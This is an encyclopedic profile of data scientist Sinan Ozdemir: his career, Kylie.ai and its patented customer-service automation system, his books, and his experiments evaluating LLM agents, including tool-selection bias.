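# Sinan Ozdemir: his career, his companies and his teaching on language models

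## Education, lecturing and career

Sinan Ozdemir is an American data scientist, author and entrepreneur who lives in San Francisco. He studied pure mathematics at Johns Hopkins University and then co-founded Kylie.ai, which made customer-service software that could answer questions and carry out tasks in other programs. Another firm bought Kylie.ai in 2019. Today he writes, teaches and advises companies about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

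Most of the public record of Ozdemir's early career comes from Ozdemir himself, through author biographies and seven interviews on the data-science podcast SuperDataScience between January 2017 and January 2026. The interviews are the better source because he explains how one job led to another. However, they are friendly, and Jon Krohn, the host since 2021, also runs the Pearson book series that published Ozdemir's tenth book, *Building Agentic AI*.

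### Johns Hopkins and early teaching

Ozdemir has a bachelor's and a master's degree in pure mathematics from Johns Hopkins, according to the biography that accompanies SuperDataScience's *LLM Benchmarks Are Lying to You* (2025). As a graduate student he worked on cryptography and on algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. In SuperDataScience's *SDS Podcast Episode 21*, he recalled that a friend who was starting a company had asked him to be its first intern. He knew the mathematics but could not code, so his colleagues spent a summer teaching him R, a programming language for statistics. He estimated that it took another two or three years before he felt comfortable calling himself a data scientist.

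The author biography in Ozdemir's *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* (2023) traces his start in data science to his time as a lecturer at Johns Hopkins rather than to his internship. Both accounts can be true, since he was still a student there when he took the internship, but the internship account is earlier and much more specific.

This account of his lecturing rests on author profiles and interviews, none of which gives dates, a department or a course title. In SuperDataScience's *Conversational A.I* (2021), Krohn introduced him as a former teaching assistant and adjunct lecturer at Hopkins. Most profiles say he taught data science, but the 2025 biography lists AI and mathematics. An early biography from Packt, the publisher of his first book, says he lectured on data science for several years at Hopkins and at General Assembly, a company that runs professional courses, before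 he founded a business. That business went through a start-up programme in 2015, so he must have begun lecturing before then.

He also taught calculus and statistics full-time at an online high school for a while. For about two years he taught mathematics in Maryland prisons through a Goucher College programme that gave the prisoners credit towards a degree. In early 2021 he said he had done this a little over five years before. He drove to the prison a couple of times a week for classes and office hours, and taught first-year calculus as he would have at any university. He told SuperDataScience that it was among the best teaching experiences of his life, Hopkins included.

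Ozdemir taught at General Assembly in Washington and San Francisco. By January 2017 he was head data science instructor at the San Francisco branch, where he also wrote material for the online courses. Most of his students wanted a new career or a better position in their current one. He made a point of having them put their machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past examples, on working websites. He thought even a very accurate model was worthless if nobody could use it, and a website, unlike a blog post, lets people use it. One student built a model from open crime statistics, with a site that took a visitor's location in San Francisco and the time of day and mapped where a crime was most likely within half a mile.

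### Legion Analytics, Kylie.ai and Directly

While teaching, Ozdemir co-founded Legion Analytics and served as its chief technology officer (CTO). His co-founder, Jamasen Rodriguez, had also been at Johns Hopkins, had managed sales teams, and thought software could do part of their work. Legion's program analyzed a client's existing customers, identified likely new ones, e-mailed them, followed up, and used the responses to improve its later choices. The founders took the company through the first batch of a fellowship run by Y Combinator, the Californian start-up accelerator. The automated e-mails drew so many replies that clients could not keep up. This led to Kylie, which drafted the answers.

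In the January 2017 interview, Ozdemir told SuperDataScience that Kylie had been in development for almost a year and had been a product for two weeks. Going by those dates, the founders entered Y Combinator in 2015 with sales software, and the program that wrote text came afterwards. Later profiles blur this sequence. The 2025 biography describes the company as one of the first generative-AI start-ups to enter Y Combinator.

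Directly, a customer-support company in San Francisco, bought Kylie.ai in September 2019 and made Ozdemir its director of data science. As a founder, he had done whatever kept a very small firm running, including server maintenance. At Directly, other teams took over that work, so he could concentrate on the models. The company recruited people around the world who knew a client's product well to help with its customer support. Ozdemir's group added chatbots, which human experts monitored and corrected in the background.

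The human experts mattered because a chatbot can't answer questions about subjects missing from its training data. Directly therefore ran software that sorted customers' messages by topic, in some cases daily, to find subjects that were new to the bot. In March 2020, for example, one stock reply about COVID-19 could be enough for a company, but a travel business also had to account for the customer's destination and the rules there. Smaller events required the same speed. A software outage might last only a few hours, and customers would judge the bot by whether it could answer questions about it.

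Ozdemir likes to compare checking a bot to a proof by contradiction. His favourite proof is the one that the square root of two is irrational. Suppose that it equals a fraction *a/b* in lowest terms. Then *a²* = 2*b²*, so *a* is even and can be written 2*c*. But then *b²* = 2*c²*, so *b* is even too, and the fraction was not in lowest terms. He suggested testing a bot the same way, by first assuming that it works. Its precision, the share of its positive identifications that are correct, should then be above 80%. If the measured figure is 60%, the bot does not work. He offered this as a very rough example, and it is rough because someone has to choose the 80% threshold, while the proof requires no such choice.

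His years in the classroom also affected how he hired. He asked candidates to explain a topic for about fifteen minutes to a panel only partly made up of machine-learning engineers, and he looked above all for someone who could teach the team something it did not know.

### Shiba, LoopGenius and Crucible

Ozdemir was still at Directly in early 2021. It is unclear when he left, but his next recorded post was as founder and CTO of Shiba, according to *Sinan Ozdemir*, a profile from the publisher Manning that appears beside a book of his from August 2022. The profile describes him as in charge of the machine-learning models and "Web3 components" of the company's social commerce platform. Social commerce is selling through social networks, and Web3 is a loose term for online services built on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The profile doesn't mention Shiba's customers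 or what became of the company, and it still describes the job in the present tense, apparently because it hasn't been updated.

LoopGenius is better documented. Krohn introduced Ozdemir as its founder and CTO in July 2025. The *LoopGenius* entry on GetLatka, a site that collects figures about software companies, gives 2023 as the founding year and names Jamasen Rodriguez, the partner from Legion Analytics, as chief executive. LoopGenius sells to people who are starting or running small businesses. Its software builds a web page where prospective customers can join a waiting list, identifies the social networks most likely to reach them, and runs the marketing. The idea is recognisably Legion's, now aimed at one-person firms and beginners. GetLatka, which mixes company-reported figures with its own estimates, puts revenue at $440,000 in 2025, with four staff and no outside investment.

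The link to Crucible is weaker. Senior Executive's *Sinan Ozdemir* gives him the vague title of "AI Thought Leader" there and does not call him a founder. The same page describes Crucible as a company of two to ten people that helps other companies train and launch their own AI models.

An LLM is a machine-learning model trained on a very large amount of text to predict words, or pieces of words, from the words around them. Chatbots write by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Other models are trained to fill in a blank anywhere in a passage. BERT, an early example from Google, cannot hold a conversation, but Ozdemir said in SuperDataScience's *Building Agents 101* that it classifies text almost as well as a huge GPT model. BERT has only about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while he puts GPT's count at a trillion or more.

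Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing model instead, training it further on a much smaller set of examples from their own work, such as past support conversations that ended well. They then need a test set of questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. Ozdemir points out in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a piece in his newsletter, that without one the engineers cannot tell whether the training worked. Senior Executive's one-line description of Crucible is too short to show how much of this work it does for its clients.

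### Advising, consulting and the podcast

Ozdemir's main advisory post came through Akshay Bhushan, who took his course at General Assembly, later became a partner at the venture capital firm Tola Capital, and invited him to advise it. An undated copy of Ozdemir's personal site, *Sinan Ozdemir*, lists him as Tola's expert in residence. He told SuperDataScience in 2025 that he had expected to work out which start-ups were lying, but much of the work turned out to be teaching. He shows the investors how the technology works and what to ask a company that makes a particular promise, so that next time they may not need to call him. He leaves the business judgement to them. He has since become an angel investor in very young companies, and meets some of their founders around Y Combinator's San Francisco base.

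His consulting clients have included Adobe, Brady Corporation and Coefficient, according to *Sinan Ozdemir*, his profile on Maven, a site that sells courses. Brady makes identification products and specialty materials, and on his website he describes helping it adopt AI. Coefficient makes software that connects company data to Google Sheets and Excel, and he worked on adding AI features to it. His descriptions of this work are brief and don't include results.

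Ozdemir starts by asking the client to describe the existing process, and says that about half the time the client cannot quite do it. By then going through the process step by step, he can tell nine times out of ten whether the job calls for a workflow or an agent.

In a workflow, the developer fixes the steps in advance. The program takes a question, looks up relevant documents, inserts them into a prewritten prompt, sends the prompt to an LLM and displays the reply. The LLM writes the reply but doesn't determine the next step. An agent is an LLM that has tools, such as web search or permission to read files, and chooses which to use and when. Ozdemir's example is an online shop that wants to recommend products. If it uses a simple keyword search, a workflow is enough. If customers under 18 fall under one set of rules and adults without an account under another, with further exceptions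 at every step, an agent becomes more attractive, as does a hybrid in which the LLM only picks one of a few fixed paths.

Ozdemir thinks a workflow can nearly always do the same job as an agent, and that the choice between them depends on how large the workflow would grow and whether anyone could maintain it. But once an agent has five or ten tools, the developer can no longer be sure in what order it will use them or how many unnecessary searches it will make.

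Ozdemir also sells video consultations on the marketplace Intro. His page, *Sinan Ozdemir*, lists a price of $400 a session, with a quarter of the proceeds promised to an animal charity. The sessions cover anything from building agents to finding a technical co-founder.

Ozdemir and his friend Bhushan started the podcast *Practically Intelligent* in 2023, after Bhushan, who met many interesting people through his work, proposed that they interview some of them. The podcast aims to make technical subjects accessible and has featured founders, designers and researchers. According to Audible, the guest in August 2024 was Rich Skrenta, who runs the Common Crawl Foundation. New episodes are infrequent, with numbers 19, 20 and 21 released in April, June and December 2025.

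The sources only partly show which of these posts he still holds in late 2026. He is most likely still writing and teaching, since in January 2026 *Building Agentic AI* had just gone on sale and he was halfway through a three-week course for O'Reilly, the technical publisher. He is almost as likely to still be advising. Coursera's profile, *Sinan Ozdemir*, is recent enough to mention that book and describes him as an adviser to investors and enterprises. These probably still include Tola Capital, although the last dated confirmation is from July 2025. The last dated source that calls him CTO of LoopGenius is also from that month, and Coursera lists it only as one of the companies he has founded. The profiles conflict on Coefficient. Maven lists it under "Previously at", while the copy of his site marks it as current. However, Maven also lists O'Reilly under "Previously at", so the heading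 is weak evidence that he has left Coefficient.

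## Kylie.ai: how its system worked and how it was sold

Ozdemir and Jamasen Rodriguez founded Kylie.ai in 2014, according to Directly's (2019) press release about buying the company. Built In's *Kylie.ai*, a profile on a site for technology jobs, gives 2016. Both dates may be right, since Legion Analytics came first. The founders probably started that firm in 2014 and began work on Kylie in 2016.

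### The Fellowship and the first products

The firm went through the Y Combinator Fellowship, which was much smaller than Y Combinator's main accelerator programme. Altman (2015), in *YC Fellowship*, announced it as an experiment for teams with an idea or a prototype but no money from investors. Each team received a $12,000 grant and eight weeks of advice, by video if they did not want to move to California. The main programme lasted three months and paid $120,000 for 7% of each company, according to Ohanian (2016), in *Applications for YC S16 and Fellowship Are Now Open*.

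Hale (2016) reported in *Fellowship V2* that Y Combinator received more than 6,000 applications for the first Fellowship batch and took 32 start-ups. Of those, 22 later applied to the main programme and six got in. Ozdemir doesn't claim that his firm was one of the six, and on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products, he calls himself a former Y Combinator Fellow. From the second batch on, Y Combinator paid $20,000 for a 1.5% stake. Legion is not among the second-batch companies listed in Y Combinator's *First Fellowship Virtual Demo Day* (2016), which fits Ozdemir's recollection that it was in the first. Y Combinator ran the Fellowship three times before replacing it with an online course (Altman, 2016, *YC Changes*).

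According to Ozdemir's personal site, he went through "the Y Combinator accelerator program" with Kylie.ai. But halfway through the eight-week program, Rodriguez was still presenting Legion's sales tool in his launch post on Product Hunt's *Legion Analytics* page.

Kylie began as a sales tool, which a podcast notice, Product Hunt's *World of Sales*, billed as "the first fully autonomous A.I. sales rep". By April 2017 the founders were offering it to automate answers to customer-service requests.

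They launched a simpler product, the Kylie.ai Bubble, on 6 March 2018 (hunted.space, *Kylie.ai Bubble*). A business entered the web address of its help pages and received a chat window to put on its site. In the comments on Rodriguez's launch post, *Kylie.ai Bubble*, Ozdemir explained that the software collected questions and answers from one help page or hundreds and used them to answer customers in real time. Rodriguez presented it as a first line of defence against repetitive questions, with no human behind the chat window. Two of the few people who commented objected to the price, a monthly fee plus $0.20 per response. One said that competitors charged a flat fee for much the same thing. Rodriguez replied that the company was still testing the price.

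The founders published very little about their funding or customers. Ozdemir calls Kylie.ai "venture-backed". Its entry in madrimasd's start-up database, *Kylie.ai*, lists two seed rounds and a convertible round (usually a loan that can turn into shares), but no amounts or investors. The entry lists two to ten staff, while Built In's profile lists 18 and mentions Fortune 500 customers without naming any.

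### The sale to Directly

Directly announced the purchase on 12 November 2019, about two months after the September date usually given for the deal. SiliconANGLE's *Directly Software buys conversational AI startup Kylie.ai* (2019) reported that Directly already sold virtual agents that could help customers troubleshoot a device or explain a company's products. It wanted Kylie.ai's software because it could also carry out customers' requests, such as processing a refund, return or cancellation, or tracking an order. These tasks require access to a company's internal systems, and Directly valued Kylie.ai's ability to work with those systems without much custom integration. It planned to offer the combined product to all its customers by spring 2020.

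Rodriguez, who had been chief executive, took a role in business development, and Ozdemir took one in data science. The companies did not disclose the price, according to destinationCRM's *Directly Acquires AI Startup Kylie.ai* (2019).

In the press release, Directly credited Kylie.ai with cutting clients' digital support volume by as much as 50% and phone volume by as much as 70%. The Built In profile gives ranges of 25–50% for chat and 35–70% for phone, so Directly quoted the top of each. Neither source names a client or explains how the reductions were measured. The method matters because a customer who gives up on the chatbot lowers the volume as much as one who gets an answer.

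### How the patented system worked

The fullest description of the technology is US patent 11,366,857, *Artificial intelligence communications agent* (Rodriquez and Ozdemir, 2022), where Rodriguez's name is spelled with a *q*. Its central idea is to copy what good customer-service representatives write to customers and what they do on their computers while they write it. The company called this cloning, and in some of its publicity it spoke of cloning employees' personalities. The patented method copies only which reply and which clicks follow a given message.

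In one of the inventors' examples, a bank customer wants to notify the bank of an upcoming trip. A human representative would ask for the last four digits of the customer's Social Security number, the destination and the time of travel, enter these in the bank's system, and confirm how long the notice will last. To automate this, Kylie.ai's system first needs records of representatives doing it.

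Kylie.ai's software collects transcripts of chats, e-mails and phone calls, along with recordings of what the representative does on the computer. The recordings log mouse movements, button clicks and the text typed into each field. The software then matches the transcripts and recordings by time. In a sample conversation about an unpaid bill, the representative opens the customer's account at 9:43, checks at 9:47 how late the payment is, and at 9:48 tells the customer the amount due. Without the recording, the data would not show how the representative found the amount.

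Next, the software groups the transcripts by topic, with travel notices in one cluster and password resets in another. If a conversation covers both topics, the software can put it in both clusters or split it.

Within each cluster, the software turns every customer message into a feature vector, a list of numbers that a model can process. The inventors' main method is tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives a word a high weight if the word is frequent in this message but rare in the whole collection. In its common form, the weight is

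tf-idf = (*c* / *L*) × ln(*N* / *n*)

where *c* is the number of times the word occurs in the message, *L* is the length of the message in words, *N* is the number of messages in the collection, and *n* is the number of messages that contain the word.

As an invented example, suppose the bank has 1,000 messages and a customer writes "I need to set a travel notice please", which is eight words. If "travel" occurs in 10 of the 1,000 messages, its weight is 1/8 × ln(100), or about 0.58. If "notice" occurs in 20, its weight is about 0.49. If "a" occurs in 800, its weight is about 0.03. The message's vector therefore consists mostly of "travel" and "notice", the words that identify the request.

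The method's obvious weakness is that it compares words rather than meanings. "I'm flying to Lisbon on Friday" shares no useful word with the message above. The inventors also apply dimension reduction, which compresses the vectors and can bring together words that tend to occur in the same messages. They mention a small neural network as another way to encode the text. Either might help with the Lisbon message, but only if the old transcripts contain enough messages like it.

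The software then labels each vector with what the representative did next. The label is another list, with one position for each possible reply or computer task, and it has a 1 for everything the representative did and a 0 everywhere else. The computer tasks are robotic process automation (RPA) scripts, which repeat a person's clicks, typing and look-ups in other programs. The patent includes part of a script for refunding a late delivery, which opens the customer database's website and reads the price of the order. A human or automated auditor can check a script before the system uses it.

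Software that copies representatives also copies their mistakes, so the inventors propose two remedies. The company can rate its staff, giving a highly regarded representative a score of 100 and a poor one a very low score. Ratings can be based on short conversations or satisfied customers, and these criteria will not always favour the same people. The company can also supply its written policies, and the software can exclude any behaviour that violates them from the training data.

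The system trains a separate model for each topic. The patent allows several types of model and describes the support vector machine in the most detail. For each reply or task, a support vector machine treats the messages that led to that reply or task as positive examples and the rest as negative ones, then finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. In one version, the similarity of two vectors *x* and *y* is exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between them and γ is a positive number the engineers tune. The result is 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The software then ranks the trained models by measures such as accuracy and speed.

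When a new customer writes about a trip, the system converts the message to a vector and picks a model for that topic and means of communication. The model returns a recommended reply and a set of RPA tasks. The system puts the tasks in a queue, where human representatives can add their own. A program carries out the tasks, and the system inserts the results in the reply, such as the date the travel notice ends, which an RPA task fetched from the bank's system.

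Company policy overrides the model. In the bill example, a customer writes "I'm looking to pay my bill", and the model recommends task 17 with 89% confidence. The task returns a figure of 91 days for the account. Under the company's policy, accounts more than 90 days late go to the collections department, so the system tells the customer that it has to transfer the conversation. (The inventors call the 91 days the account's age, although the policy is about lateness.)

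If the customer changes the subject, the system can change models but keep the same synthesised voice, so the customer doesn't notice the switch. If no model fits, it can use the closest one or hand over to a person. For databases that outsiders cannot reach, the inventors planned for a program at the call centre to operate one of its terminals as an employee would.

### The 80% success rate

The inventors write that such systems "can achieve up to 80% success rates" and take only days to set up. They report no test to support this, and they don't define success, identify a client or say how many conversations the figure covers. The 80% is also a best case, so the typical result could be far lower.

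The patent describes a way to test the models. The engineers train them on 90% of the data and measure them on the other 10% to rank them against each other. The procedure is sound, but the patent contains no results from it. The labels record what human representatives did, so a high score would show only that a model imitates them well. A client would also want to know whether customers got their refunds or travel notices, and finding that out would require following the conversations to the end.

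Patent applicants have to explain how to build an invention but don't have to show how well it performs, so it is normal to leave out results. The 80% is probably the inventors' sales estimate.

### The claim to an early AI agent

Maven's profile of Ozdemir calls Kylie.ai "one of the world's first AI agents with computer use capability", and his own site uses nearly the same words. Coursera says he "holds a patent on an autonomous AI agent system". He is one of two inventors on the patent, but the company Directly owns it.

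The dates favour Ozdemir, although he did not yet have a patent in 2018. The inventors filed a provisional application on 21 August 2018, which secured an early date but which the patent office does not examine. They filed the full application on 19 August 2019, two days before the one-year deadline, and the office granted the patent on 21 June 2022. The refund script in the patent is only a sample, but its creation date of 3 May 2018 is weak evidence that the founders had a format for recorded tasks by then. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, in January 2025 (Willison, 2025), more than five years after Kylie.ai's full application.

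"Computer use" is also a fair description of Kylie.ai's patented system. Today's computer-use agents observe a computer through screenshots or a web page's code, and act on it by mouse, keyboard or running code, according to a survey by Sager and co-authors. Kylie.ai's system could reproduce mouse and keyboard input, read what was on a screen and use the result in its next step. Like current agents, it could therefore work with programs designed for people, without a special connection to each one.

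The term "AI agent" is harder to defend. Ozdemir now uses it for an LLM that chooses its own tools, as does Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in a passage that Willison quotes. Kylie.ai's system had no LLM. Its replies were sentences from past conversations with blanks for details such as the customer's name or balance, and its actions were scripts made from recordings of human representatives using their computers. In the patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, the models learn from transcripts of human representatives, and the broadest claim on training also requires their recorded computer actions. A current agent looks at an unfamiliar web page and works out what to click. Kylie.ai's recorder also captured web pages and could take screenshots, but it did so to learn what a human was doing. The system had no script for a kind of request that no representative had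 handled.

Kylie.ai's system most closely resembled the hybrid of workflow and agent that Ozdemir describes today, except that a classifier picked the path and the paths came from watching employees at work. Fixed scripts have an advantage over a freely acting agent because a manager can read every script before it runs.

Ozdemir's profiles do not establish whether the system was "one of the first", because they do not compare it with any other. The patent does not establish this either, because it covers a particular way of learning replies and actions from human representatives, which is much narrower than the general idea of an AI that operates a computer.

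Ozdemir's site lists three more patents. They cover machine learning for pet health records, a method of grouping data at several levels, and predictive routing for customer service. The routing patent also belongs to Directly.

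## Books, courses and a method of testing

Ozdemir has written or co-written six books since 2016. Two of them have had later editions, which brings the number of publications to nine.

| Year | Book | Publisher | Co-authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | *Principles of Data Science* | Packt | – |
| 2018 | *Feature Engineering Made Easy* | Packt | Divya Susarla |
| 2018 | *Principles of Data Science*, second edition | Packt | Sunil Kakade, Marco Tibaldeschi |
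| 2018 | *Hands-On Machine Learning for Cybersecurity* | Packt | Soma Halder |
| 2022 | *Feature Engineering Bookcamp* | Manning | – |
| 2023 | *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* | Addison-Wesley | – |
| 2024 | *Principles of Data Science*, third edition | Packt | – |
| 2024 | *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models*, second edition | Addison-Wesley | – |
| 2025 | *Building Agentic AI* | Addison-Wesley | – |

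Maven calls Ozdemir a "10-time author", and he told SuperDataScience in January 2026 that *Building Agentic AI* was his tenth book. Neither gives a list, but they are probably counting editions, and the tenth item may be the video edition of *Feature Engineering Bookcamp*, which Manning lists separately. Shop catalogues can make the count look higher, because one bookshop sells *Building Agentic AI* under an earlier title, *Applied AI for Building Intelligent Systems*, with the same ISBN. Ozdemir had wanted a title along those lines because the book covers more than agents.

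### From data science to agents

*Principles of Data Science* is for beginners. It covers the mathematics, statistics and programming behind machine learning, and the current edition adds large pre-trained models and ways to reduce bias, according to the e-book shop Ebookpoint. The cybersecurity book is for people who want to add machine learning to security products.

The other two early books are about feature engineering, the work of turning raw data into inputs that a model can learn from, such as the tf-idf word weights in Kylie.ai's patent. *Feature Engineering Made Easy* covers the whole process, and *Feature Engineering Bookcamp* teaches it through six coding projects from fields such as finance and healthcare.

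*Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* is for people who want to build products with LLMs and may never have used one in code. The first edition starts with semantic search, which finds documents by meaning rather than by shared words, and ends with deploying a model. Ozdemir also builds a recommendation engine, a program that predicts the genres of anime, and a small chatbot called SAWYER. In one case study, he fine-tuned DistilBERT and GPT-3.5 on the same app reviews. DistilBERT, with 70 million parameters, did about as well as GPT-3.5, which he says has 175 billion, and was nearly twice as fast.

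The second edition came out a year later with twelve chapters instead of nine. Ozdemir added one on agents and document retrieval, one on alignment and one on evaluation.

Addison-Wesley, a Pearson imprint, published *Building Agentic AI* on 16 November 2025. The book has 17 numbered case studies and is for readers who know some Python and some machine learning. Ozdemir organised it around tasks rather than particular models so that it would date more slowly. He admitted to SuperDataScience that this was partly laziness, since he did not want to update the book every year.

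One case study automates selling Ozdemir's own books. The first agent searches the web for university lecturers who teach AI, the second reads their syllabuses and decides whether the book suits their classes, and the third e-mails them. The first agent can run on a small, cheap model because the second checks its work. The second needs a stronger model because each wrong approval leads to an unwanted e-mail to a stranger. Ozdemir tried the agents by chatting with them and didn't measure their accuracy in that chapter, although he wrote that the system needed more than that before anyone could trust it at scale.

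Krohn has praised the book highly, but he also edited it. He reported in January 2026 that it was among the ten best-selling AI books on Amazon, with 4.7 stars after several dozen customer reviews. The ranking and reviews are evidence that buyers liked the book, but they don't show whether its experiments are sound.

The courses cover much of the same material. Ozdemir teaches live classes and records videos for Pearson and O'Reilly on subjects including ChatGPT, agents and document retrieval. His longest video course is about evaluation, and he has described it once as nine or ten hours long and once as twelve. Manning sells a 41-minute course in which Ozdemir builds an engine that recommends art.

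### Building a test set

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ozdemir advises using public benchmarks only to shortlist models, then testing those models on examples from your own task. The test set can be small and homemade. In a July 2024 newsletter post, he made one for a chatbot that answers questions about US Social Security.

He took just over 100 frequently asked questions and their answers from the agency's website. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and puts them in the LLM's prompt. To test the retrieval, he picked about a fifth of the pages and had GPT-4 write ten questions that each page could answer, five in English and the rest in Spanish, Chinese and French. That gave him 220 questions with a known correct page. The search ranked the correct page first about 84% of the time. He could then add a component and see whether that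 figure rose.

He warned readers that he couldn't check the questions in languages he doesn't read. The test set has another weakness, because GPT-4 wrote every question from the site and so each one had an answer there. Real users also ask things that no page covers, and a test set like this doesn't test how the chatbot would respond to them.

Ozdemir next picks a measure by asking which kind of mistake matters more. Precision, the measure in his rough test for chatbots, falls with every wrong "yes". Recall is the share of the cases deserving a "yes" that the model caught. A factory that uses a model to approve aircraft parts wants high precision and can accept throwing away some good parts. Someone using a model to pick promising LinkedIn posts might care more about the good posts it rejects.

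Then he changes one thing at a time. One client insisted on using reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ozdemir ran the same questions at low and high reasoning effort and got nearly the same answers. He suspected a mistake, repeated the comparison with other models and benchmarks for the book, and found no consistent link between more reasoning and better scores. He told SuperDataScience that where reasoning did help, accuracy rose by perhaps one or two per cent and the cost doubled. He concludes that developers should check whether reasoning helps before paying for it. His results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

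He also looks at how a system reached its answer. In another case study, he gave GPT-4.1 a tool for searching Airbnb's policies and told it always to find a relevant article before answering. In 5% of cases, it answered without using the tool. A test that scored only the answers would have missed this whenever the answer was correct.

### The workflow against the agent

The fullest example of the method is in chapter 4 of *Building Agentic AI*, where Ozdemir compares a fixed workflow with an agent. He tests both on BIRD, a public benchmark in which a system must answer plain-English questions by querying a database in SQL, the standard language for databases. BIRD also supplies "evidence", short hints about how a database records things.

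The workflow finds the evidence most relevant to the question, puts it in a prompt, has the LLM write a query, and runs the query.

The agent got the question and three tools. One searched the evidence, one returned the database's schema (its tables, columns and the links between them), and one ran a query. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model at the time, with the temperature set to 0, which made the output as repeatable as possible.

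In about a fifth of the conversations, it never checked the schema, which a careful programmer would have done. In one of these, it guessed a working query from the evidence alone. It occasionally used no tools. Most of those answers were wrong, but it got two chemistry questions right from prior knowledge.

Grading the two systems was harder than running them. For the workflow, Ozdemir could compare the output of its query with that of the correct query. The agent replied in sentences, so he had a second LLM, Llama 4 Scout, compare each reply with the correct answer and score it from 0 to 3, with only a 3 counting as correct. He chose a grader from a different company than the agent's model in case models score related models too highly. He read about 5% of the responses himself and agreed with the grader on the vast majority, though he prints several of its mistakes.

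The agent scored about 51%. Ozdemir concluded that the workflow was about as accurate and "far cheaper and faster".

The conclusion about cost and time is better supported than the one about accuracy. Ozdemir measured cost and time in the same way for both systems, and the difference has an obvious cause, since the agent had to make extra calls to fetch information that the workflow put in the prompt. The accuracy comparison is looser because the two systems were graded differently. A query that returns the right answer plus an unwanted column could fail an exact comparison, while the same answer in a sentence could get full marks. The grader could also err in the other direction. Ozdemir states the difference in grading under his chart and notes that one could grade the agent's SQL too, which would have settled the matter.

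The task also suits a workflow because nearly every BIRD question needs the same few steps, which leaves little for an agent to decide. In 2026 Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues studied the costs of agentic systems for writing SQL, on BIRD and two other benchmarks. They say these systems have significantly improved accuracy but often need substantial money and computing. Ozdemir's finding on cost therefore fits the wider research, but his finding on accuracy may not hold for agents more elaborate than his.

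### An agent with a notebook

In his next test, he emptied the evidence database and gave the agent a fourth tool that let it write notes for itself and search them later, which his workflow could not do. The idea comes from a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory.

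Ozdemir ran the agent on two sets of questions. The first was about 40% of BIRD. The second was about the same size, but he built it from a tenth of BIRD by having GPT-5 rephrase each question three times. For example, GPT-5 rephrased "Where is Amy Firth's hometown?" as "In which place did Amy Firth grow up?"

On the ordinary questions the agent took notes but did not noticeably improve. On the set with rephrasings, its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 67.2% as it went along. (For this experiment he also accepted a score of 2, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 51%.)

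The rise is large, but it mostly shows that the agent did better when it got the same question reworded. A note on how to find Amy Firth's hometown is nearly a complete solution to the rephrased version. If the agent had been learning how the databases work in general, the notes should have helped on the ordinary questions too, and they didn't. Doing better on repeated questions could still be valuable to a company whose customers keep asking the same things. The agent also took notes more often on the rephrased set, and Ozdemir says he doesn't know why.

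### Does the first tool have an advantage?

In November 2024 Ozdemir tested how agents choose tools, one of the decisions that separate an agent from a workflow. A developer describes the available tools in a list in the prompt, and Ozdemir checked whether the order of the list affected the choice, which it should not. *Evaluating AI Agent Tool Selection*, a post in his newsletter AI Office Hours, describes the test.

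He gave an agent five tools and some simple tasks, most of which had one obvious tool. "Check the status of my NFT listings" called for the cryptocurrency tool, and "Convert 98 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius using Python" for the Python tool. For each task and model, he shuffled the list of tools ten times, each time recording the positions of the right tool and the tool the model picked. He tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Meta and Google.

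If the order of the tools had no effect, the models would pick each position about as often as it held the right tool. On average they picked the first position 9.51% more often than that, and the later positions less often. OpenAI's models showed this bias too, not only the weaker open models.

The 9.51% is relative to how often the first tool was the right choice. With five tools, each position should hold the right one about 20% of the time, so the models picked the first tool about 21.9% of the time, or roughly two extra choices in every hundred. That may still matter in a product that makes thousands of tool choices a day, especially if a wrong choice sends an e-mail or changes a record.

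The test has several limits besides its easy tasks. The figure is an average over models that differed considerably in accuracy, and the post gives no margin of error for it. Ozdemir also used his own agent framework, Squad Goals, which prompts for tool calls in ordinary text instead of using the tool-calling feature now built into many models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but he told readers not to conclude that it was the best model for agents, since he had tested only his own framework, tools and data.

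Ozdemir has weaker evidence for his explanation of the bias than for the bias itself. He attributes it to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which LLMs use information at the start and end of a prompt better than information in between. Tools late in the list would then sit nearer the middle of the whole prompt, where the model might overlook them. For *Building Agentic AI*, he demonstrated the problem by hiding his birthday among random trivia in a long prompt, and some models couldn't find it when it was in certain places. But a list of five tools is short, and he didn't test whether its place in the prompt mattered. He could have kept the tools in the same order and moved the entire list to the end of the prompt. If his explanation is right, the model should then have chosen the last tool more often.

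*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) later reported that GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, given two identical tools, used the first more often. This makes Ozdemir's explanation, that tools get lost in the middle of a list, look incomplete at best, because a list of two has no middle.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, ran a larger test. They collected ten groups of five real online services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its five services could handle. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each service came first once. Their measure of positional bias is

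δ = ½ × Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/5|

where *Pᵢ* is the share of choices that went to position *i*. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move for all five positions to come out equal. It is 0 for a model that ignores order and 0.8 for one that always takes the same position.

The seven models' averages over the ten groups ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.42 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.33. Ozdemir's average would be about 0.02 by the same measure, or slightly more if the models also picked the second position too often.

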